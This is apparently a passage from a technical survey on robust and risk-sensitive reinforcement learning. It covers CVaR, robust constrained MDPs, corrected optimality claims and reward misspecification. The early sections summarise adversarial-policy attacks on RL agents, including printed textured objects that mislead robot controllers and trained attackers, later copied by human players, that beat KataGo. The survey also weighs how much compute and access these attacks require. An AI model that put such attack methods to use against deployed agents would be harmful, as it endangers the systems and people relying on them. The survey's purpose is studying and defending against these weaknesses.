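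Most of the evidence on robots comes from simulators. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists many attacks on robot controllers under the heading "adversarial policy", including one on a real robot, but the heading also covers attacks that alter observations directly. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) is closer to an attack through a shared environment. It places a specially textured cube or cylinder in view of a robot that acts on camera images. The researchers designed the textures in simulation, and the printed objects also misled the robot's policy in the real world, with slightly less success than in simulation. Developers can use the same kind of search to find and repair weaknesses. *Keep on Going* (2025) does this for humanoid robots' movements, using a learned attacker with a limited number of attack steps.

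An attacker does not have to be the victim's direct opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that third parties in a shared environment can make well-trained agents fail without interacting with them directly. The victims' rewards may be private, so the attackers learn from signs of failure, such as damage or delay. In a few experiments, existing defences did not stop these attacks. The equilibrium guarantee for two-player zero-sum games would not apply either, because there are more than two parties and their goals are not strictly opposed.

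Searching for bad states can also test what a model has learned. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses adversarial move sequences to make models trained on records of chess games predict illegal moves.

### Do the attacks need too much access?

One objection to these results is that a real attacker could not play millions of games against an unchanging victim. The computation required varies greatly between the experiments. Training an attacker for the simulated robots took about eight hours on four processor cores. The main attack on KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days, which is about six years on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Later attackers needed from less than 5% to 26% as much computation as the defended programs they beat. Even 5% of the computation used to train a large commercial system could be beyond most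 attackers' means.

Querying the policy enough times can be harder for an attacker than getting enough computation. At 20 steps per second, 20 million steps against a physical robot would take more than eleven days of continuous play, which its owner would probably notice. An attacker with a copy of the policy can run the same number of steps in private. KataGo's network is public, so limiting access to any one online version would not have prevented the attack.

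Attackers can also prepare on one system and use the result on another. Without further training, the program that learned to beat KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the program loses to amateurs and would normally have almost no chance against either opponent. If games are independent and an attacker can retry without penalty, a 3.5% chance of winning each game gives about a 50% chance of at least one win in 20 games.

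People transferred the attack much more successfully. The Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players reproduced the attack against several other leading programs. Once the weakness was known, people could exploit it without millions of queries or access to the particular victim.

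The assumption of a fixed victim is also realistic for many systems. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it. These updates would make the victim harder to study, but the original validation would not cover the updated policies.

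## Worst-case average return and safety

A robust policy, like an equilibrium policy in a game, usually has a guarantee only for its average return, so a policy with a high guaranteed average can still have a substantial chance of disaster. Some certificates instead bound the probability of reaching a given return.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose a steady policy always returns 5, while a risky policy returns 20 with probability 0.9 and −130 with probability 0.1, for an average of $18-13=5$. If these averages are the lowest over the uncertainty set, both policies have a robust value of 5, and the robust objective does not favor the steady one. If the probability of returning −130 ranges from 0 to 0.1 across the set, the risky policy has the higher average under every kernel except the worst.

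A guaranteed mean limits the chance of disaster if returns have a known maximum. If no run can return more than 20 and a return of −130 or less has probability $p$, the mean is at most $20-150p$. A mean of at least 5 then implies that $p$ is at most 0.1. The risky policy reaches this limit, so the mean and the maximum alone cannot give a stronger bound.

A designer can also make avoiding a disaster the objective, with a reward of 1 for a run without a disaster and 0 otherwise. The robust value is then the lowest probability of avoiding a disaster, which is 1 for the steady policy and 0.9 for the risky one. This objective ignores everything else about the return, including how bad the disaster is.

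### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of both the chance of a bad outcome and its size. At level $\alpha$, it is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. For the risky policy it is −130 at a level of 10%, −55 at 20%, −10 at 50% and 5 at 100%, where it equals the mean. For the steady policy it is 5 at every level. One way to compute it for a random return $Z$ is

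$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{z}\Big\{z-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(z-Z,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $z$ is a return that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest. For the risky policy at 20%, $z=20$ gives $20-5\times0.1\times150=-55$.

Banks also use value at risk, which is only the return that separates the worst outcomes from the rest. At a level of 15%, the risky policy has a value at risk of 20 and a CVaR of −80. Its value at risk would still be 20 if the disaster's return were −1,000,000.

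The link to robustness comes from a second formula, in which an adversary reweights the outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb E[\xi Z],\qquad 0\le\xi\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \mathbb E[\xi]=1.$$

At a level of 20%, the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 5, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. It raises the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.5, which lowers the mean to $0.5\times(-130)+0.5\times20=-55$, as before. The average over the worst fifth of outcomes under the estimated model therefore equals the lowest mean under any model that makes no outcome more than five times as likely as the estimated model does.

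*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) gives this as a reason to use CVaR against both bad luck and modelling errors. But like the KL sets described earlier, CVaR gives no protection against an accident to which the estimated model assigns zero probability, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

### One budget for the whole run

In a sequential problem, the outcomes are whole trajectories, and the limit of $1/\alpha$ applies to each trajectory's total probability. That probability is a product of transition probabilities, so the adversary's changes multiply along the way:

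$$\prod_{t}\frac{P'(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,\dots,s_t)}{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\;\le\;\frac1\alpha.$$

Here $P$ is the estimated kernel and $P'$ is the adversary's kernel, which may depend on the whole history. Chow and colleagues summarise the constraint as "the worst cannot happen at each time".

Suppose a robot makes two deliveries a day and loses each parcel with probability 0.1, independently. At a level of 10%, the adversary can raise probabilities by a factor of at most 10 in total across the two deliveries. Making the first loss certain uses the whole factor, so the adversary must leave the second delivery at its estimated risk. The expected number of lost parcels is $1+0.1=1.1$, which is also the average over the worst tenth of days.

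The adversary's options at the second delivery depend on what it did at the first, so the set is not rectangular. The permitted rows also change with the history. Grand-Clément points out that the results on adaptive adversaries do not apply directly, because those adversaries choose from the same set at every visit.

One way to restore rectangularity is to apply CVaR again at every step, to the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The adversary can then multiply the probability of a loss by 10 at each delivery, which makes every loss certain. For ten deliveries, this nested measure gives ten lost parcels, while the average over the worst tenth of days is 2.85.

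The nested measure also depends on when the outcomes become known. If a single event at the end of the day decided how many parcels were lost, with the same probabilities as before, the measure would give 2.85 instead of 10. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general conditions, the mean and the worst possible outcome are the only measures in the standard class of "coherent" risk measures that avoid this problem.

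### A decomposition that works only for a fixed policy

Chow and colleagues proposed a way to optimise CVaR for the whole trajectory by dynamic programming. Their method adds the current risk level to the state, using a theorem by Pflug and Pichler for a fixed policy. If the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to $s'$ by $\xi(s')$, the level changes from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\,\xi(s')$. In the delivery example, the level rises from 0.1 to 1 after the first loss, so the method evaluates the rest of the run by its ordinary average.

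Chow and colleagues optimised by letting the policy choose the best action for every combination of state and risk level. They stated that the result was optimal and that one computation gave the best policy for all risk levels. Many later algorithms used the method.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the optimality claim is false. The policy has to be fixed before the adversary reweights the trajectories, but the decomposition lets the policy respond to the adversary's weights, which can only raise the computed value.

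Their counterexample lasts one step and uses CVaR at the 50% level, which is the average return over the worst half of outcomes. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, a safe action gives 0, and a gamble gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. With the safe action, the worst half of outcomes all return 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of −50 on 20% of runs and 10 on another 30%, for an average of −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

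Let $\zeta$ be the total weight that the adversary puts on state 1. After the most harmful reweighting within each state, the two policies are worth

$$\text{gamble: }\max\{10-60\zeta,\;90\zeta-50\},\qquad \text{safe: }10-10\zeta.$$

If the policy is fixed first, the adversary picks $\zeta=0.4$ against the gamble, for a value of −14, and $\zeta=1$ against the safe action, for a value of 0. If the policy can choose its action after seeing $\zeta$, it gets the larger of the two values, and the adversary's best choice is $\zeta=0.6$, where both equal 4. The decomposition therefore gives a value of 4, although no policy achieves more than 0. A finer grid of risk levels does not remove this error.

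This error makes the computed value unsuitable as a safety guarantee because it can overstate the policy's true CVaR. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the value computed for a policy that reacts to the risk level is never below its true CVaR. They also show that one such policy may not work for all risk levels. In a version of the example with three actions in state 1, runs that start at risk levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach that state with the level at 50%, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level a user cares about.

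Methods that add the reward collected so far to the state, instead of the risk level, remain correct. They maximise the formula with $z$ over both the policy and $z$, so the order of the two maximisations does not matter. For a fixed $z$, the problem is an ordinary MDP with a larger state. However, the computation is slow because the accumulated reward can take many values.

### Safety limits that hold for every kernel

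Instead of changing how the return is averaged, a designer can measure harm separately and limit it. In a robust constrained MDP, the policy maximises its worst-case return while its expected safety cost $C$ stays within a limit $b$ for every kernel:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,P)\le b.$$

If costs are not discounted, and a disaster costs 1 and can happen only once, the expected cost equals the probability of disaster. A limit of 0.05 on expected cost then rules out the risky policy described at the start of this section. With a discount factor of 0.99, a disaster at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so the same limit would allow such disasters on almost 14% of runs. When costs vary in size, the limit again applies to the mean cost.

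The worst cases for return and safety may come from different kernels. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, which we can call work and maintenance. Work gives a reward of 1 per step, and maintenance gives no reward but counts towards a safety requirement. In the work state, one action always keeps the agent there. The other keeps it there with an unknown probability $p$, between 0.25 and 0.75, and otherwise sends it to maintenance for one step. The discount factor is 0.5.

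The worst kernel for reward has $p=0.25$, which often leaves the machine out of service, while the worst kernel for safety has $p=0.75$, which leaves it with little maintenance. If the policy must guarantee a discounted total of 0.1 maintenance steps, the best stationary policy chooses the maintenance action 42% of the time while the machine is at work and guarantees a return of 1.727. No single kernel produces both the worst-case return and the worst-case maintenance total, but each is a valid bound.

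### Why penalties can miss the best policy

Algorithms for ordinary constrained problems usually replace the limit with a penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, which alternates between improving the policy at the current penalty rate and adjusting the rate. The rate tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit and fall when it does not. The method works because of strong duality, which means that at the right rate, the best penalised value equals the best value under the limit.

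With a known kernel, strong duality holds in the maintenance example because every step is either work or maintenance. The two discounted totals always add up to 2, so more maintenance costs reward at a constant rate. With separate worst cases, a policy that guarantees $v$ of maintenance guarantees a return of

$$\frac{2-v}{1+v}.$$

This curve bends so that its middle lies below the straight line between its ends. Whatever the penalty rate, the best penalised policy is at one of the ends, and either never chooses maintenance or always does. One breaks the requirement and the other guarantees a return of only 1.455, so the method never settles on the policy that chooses maintenance 42% of the time. The penalised problem gives a value of 1.755, which is higher than any stationary policy can guarantee within the limit. (Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a requirement of 1, which no policy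 can meet because the most that any policy guarantees is 2/9. These figures apply their formulas to a requirement of 0.1.)

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) removes the gap by drawing a whole policy at random at the start of each run. This requires only that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. In the example, always choosing maintenance on 45% of runs and never choosing it on the other 55% guarantees 0.1 of maintenance and a return of 1.755, on average over the draws. Leaving the machine without maintenance on 55% of runs may be acceptable for a budget shared across many runs, but it is a poor fit for a safety requirement that each run should meet.

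### Algorithms and their limits since 2024

Even with random draws, finding the best policy for a given penalty rate remains hard. Zhang and colleagues solve this problem for one class of uncertainty sets and show that the usual approach, picking the best action in each state from the current values, fails in general. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, identify another obstacle, which affects policy gradient methods. A small change to the policy may improve the return under one kernel and worsen the safety cost under another. These effects can cancel, so the method may stop at a policy far from the best.

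Kitamura and colleagues proposed an algorithm that avoids adding the two effects, and presented it as the first guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy. They have since withdrawn that guarantee in an erratum because the proof replaced a set with its convex hull inside a min-max problem, which can change the answer. The erratum cites their later paper, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), for a proof that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets. Rectangularity therefore makes it tractable to compute the worst case for reward or for cost, but not to find the best policy under both.

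Ma and colleagues' algorithm does not use penalties. When the policy breaks a safety limit, the algorithm improves the policy on that limit, and otherwise it improves the return. After $T$ rounds, the shortfall in return and the amount by which the policy exceeds a limit are each at most of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. The second term does not shrink as $T$ grows, so for a large set, more training does not guarantee that the policy ends up within the limit. An earlier version of the paper left out this term, an error that Ma and colleagues corrected after a public review.

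*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) also avoids penalties, in this case for long-run average costs, because strong duality is not guaranteed in that setting either.

Checking a policy is much easier than finding the best one. For a rectangular set, a designer can run robust evaluation once for the return and once for the safety cost. Both results are valid however the policy was found, so even one found by trial and error can still have a sound guarantee. However, the designer has no assurance that it is the best policy.

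### Harms that the reward leaves out

All of these guarantees take the reward and cost functions as given. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 per delivery. Under the worst kernel, it succeeds 90% of the time if it cuts through a public garden and 70% of the time by road. The robust values are 9 and 7, so the robust policy cuts through the garden. If each trip through the garden does damage worth 8 that nobody included in the reward, the true worst-case values are 1 for the garden and 7 for the road.

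A larger set of kernels does not correct this, because it changes how often events happen but not the reward for them. It may even strengthen the preference for the garden, for example by adding traffic jams that make the road less reliable.

A designer who suspects the damage but does not know how heavily to penalize it can use a set of possible reward functions. If the penalty may be anything from 0 to 8, crossing the garden has a worst-case return of 1, and the robust policy takes the road. When the transition probabilities are known, this robust policy is also easier to compute than one for an MDP with uncertain transitions. The return is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, so it is linear in the rewards. Grand-Clément shows that the set then does not need to be rectangular, so one unknown penalty can affect many states. For a finite list of reward functions,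 the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

If both rewards and transitions are uncertain, the expected reward may contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown rewards. Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating one policy is then NP-hard in general for convex s-rectangular uncertainty sets. This difficulty disappears if rewards do not depend on the next state.

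A policy might also learn which reward function is true, as the learning policy in the three-state example learned $p$, but only if it can observe the rewards. In a similar example of Grand-Clément's, one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that cannot see its rewards can guarantee a return of at most 5, while one that sees the first reward can guarantee 9.5. The robot in the garden example would need some report of the damage it had done.

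None of this protects against a harm that appears in no reward function on the list. As with transition kernels, the guarantee holds only if the set contains the true one. A general allowance for unknown harms doesn't help either. If the designer assumes that either route could do up to 8 of damage, the worst cases become 1 for the garden and −1 for the road, and the robot goes back to driving through the garden. To change the decision, the designer has to know something about which actions are likely to do harm. A separate safety limit requires the same knowledge, because someone has to specify what counts as a cost.
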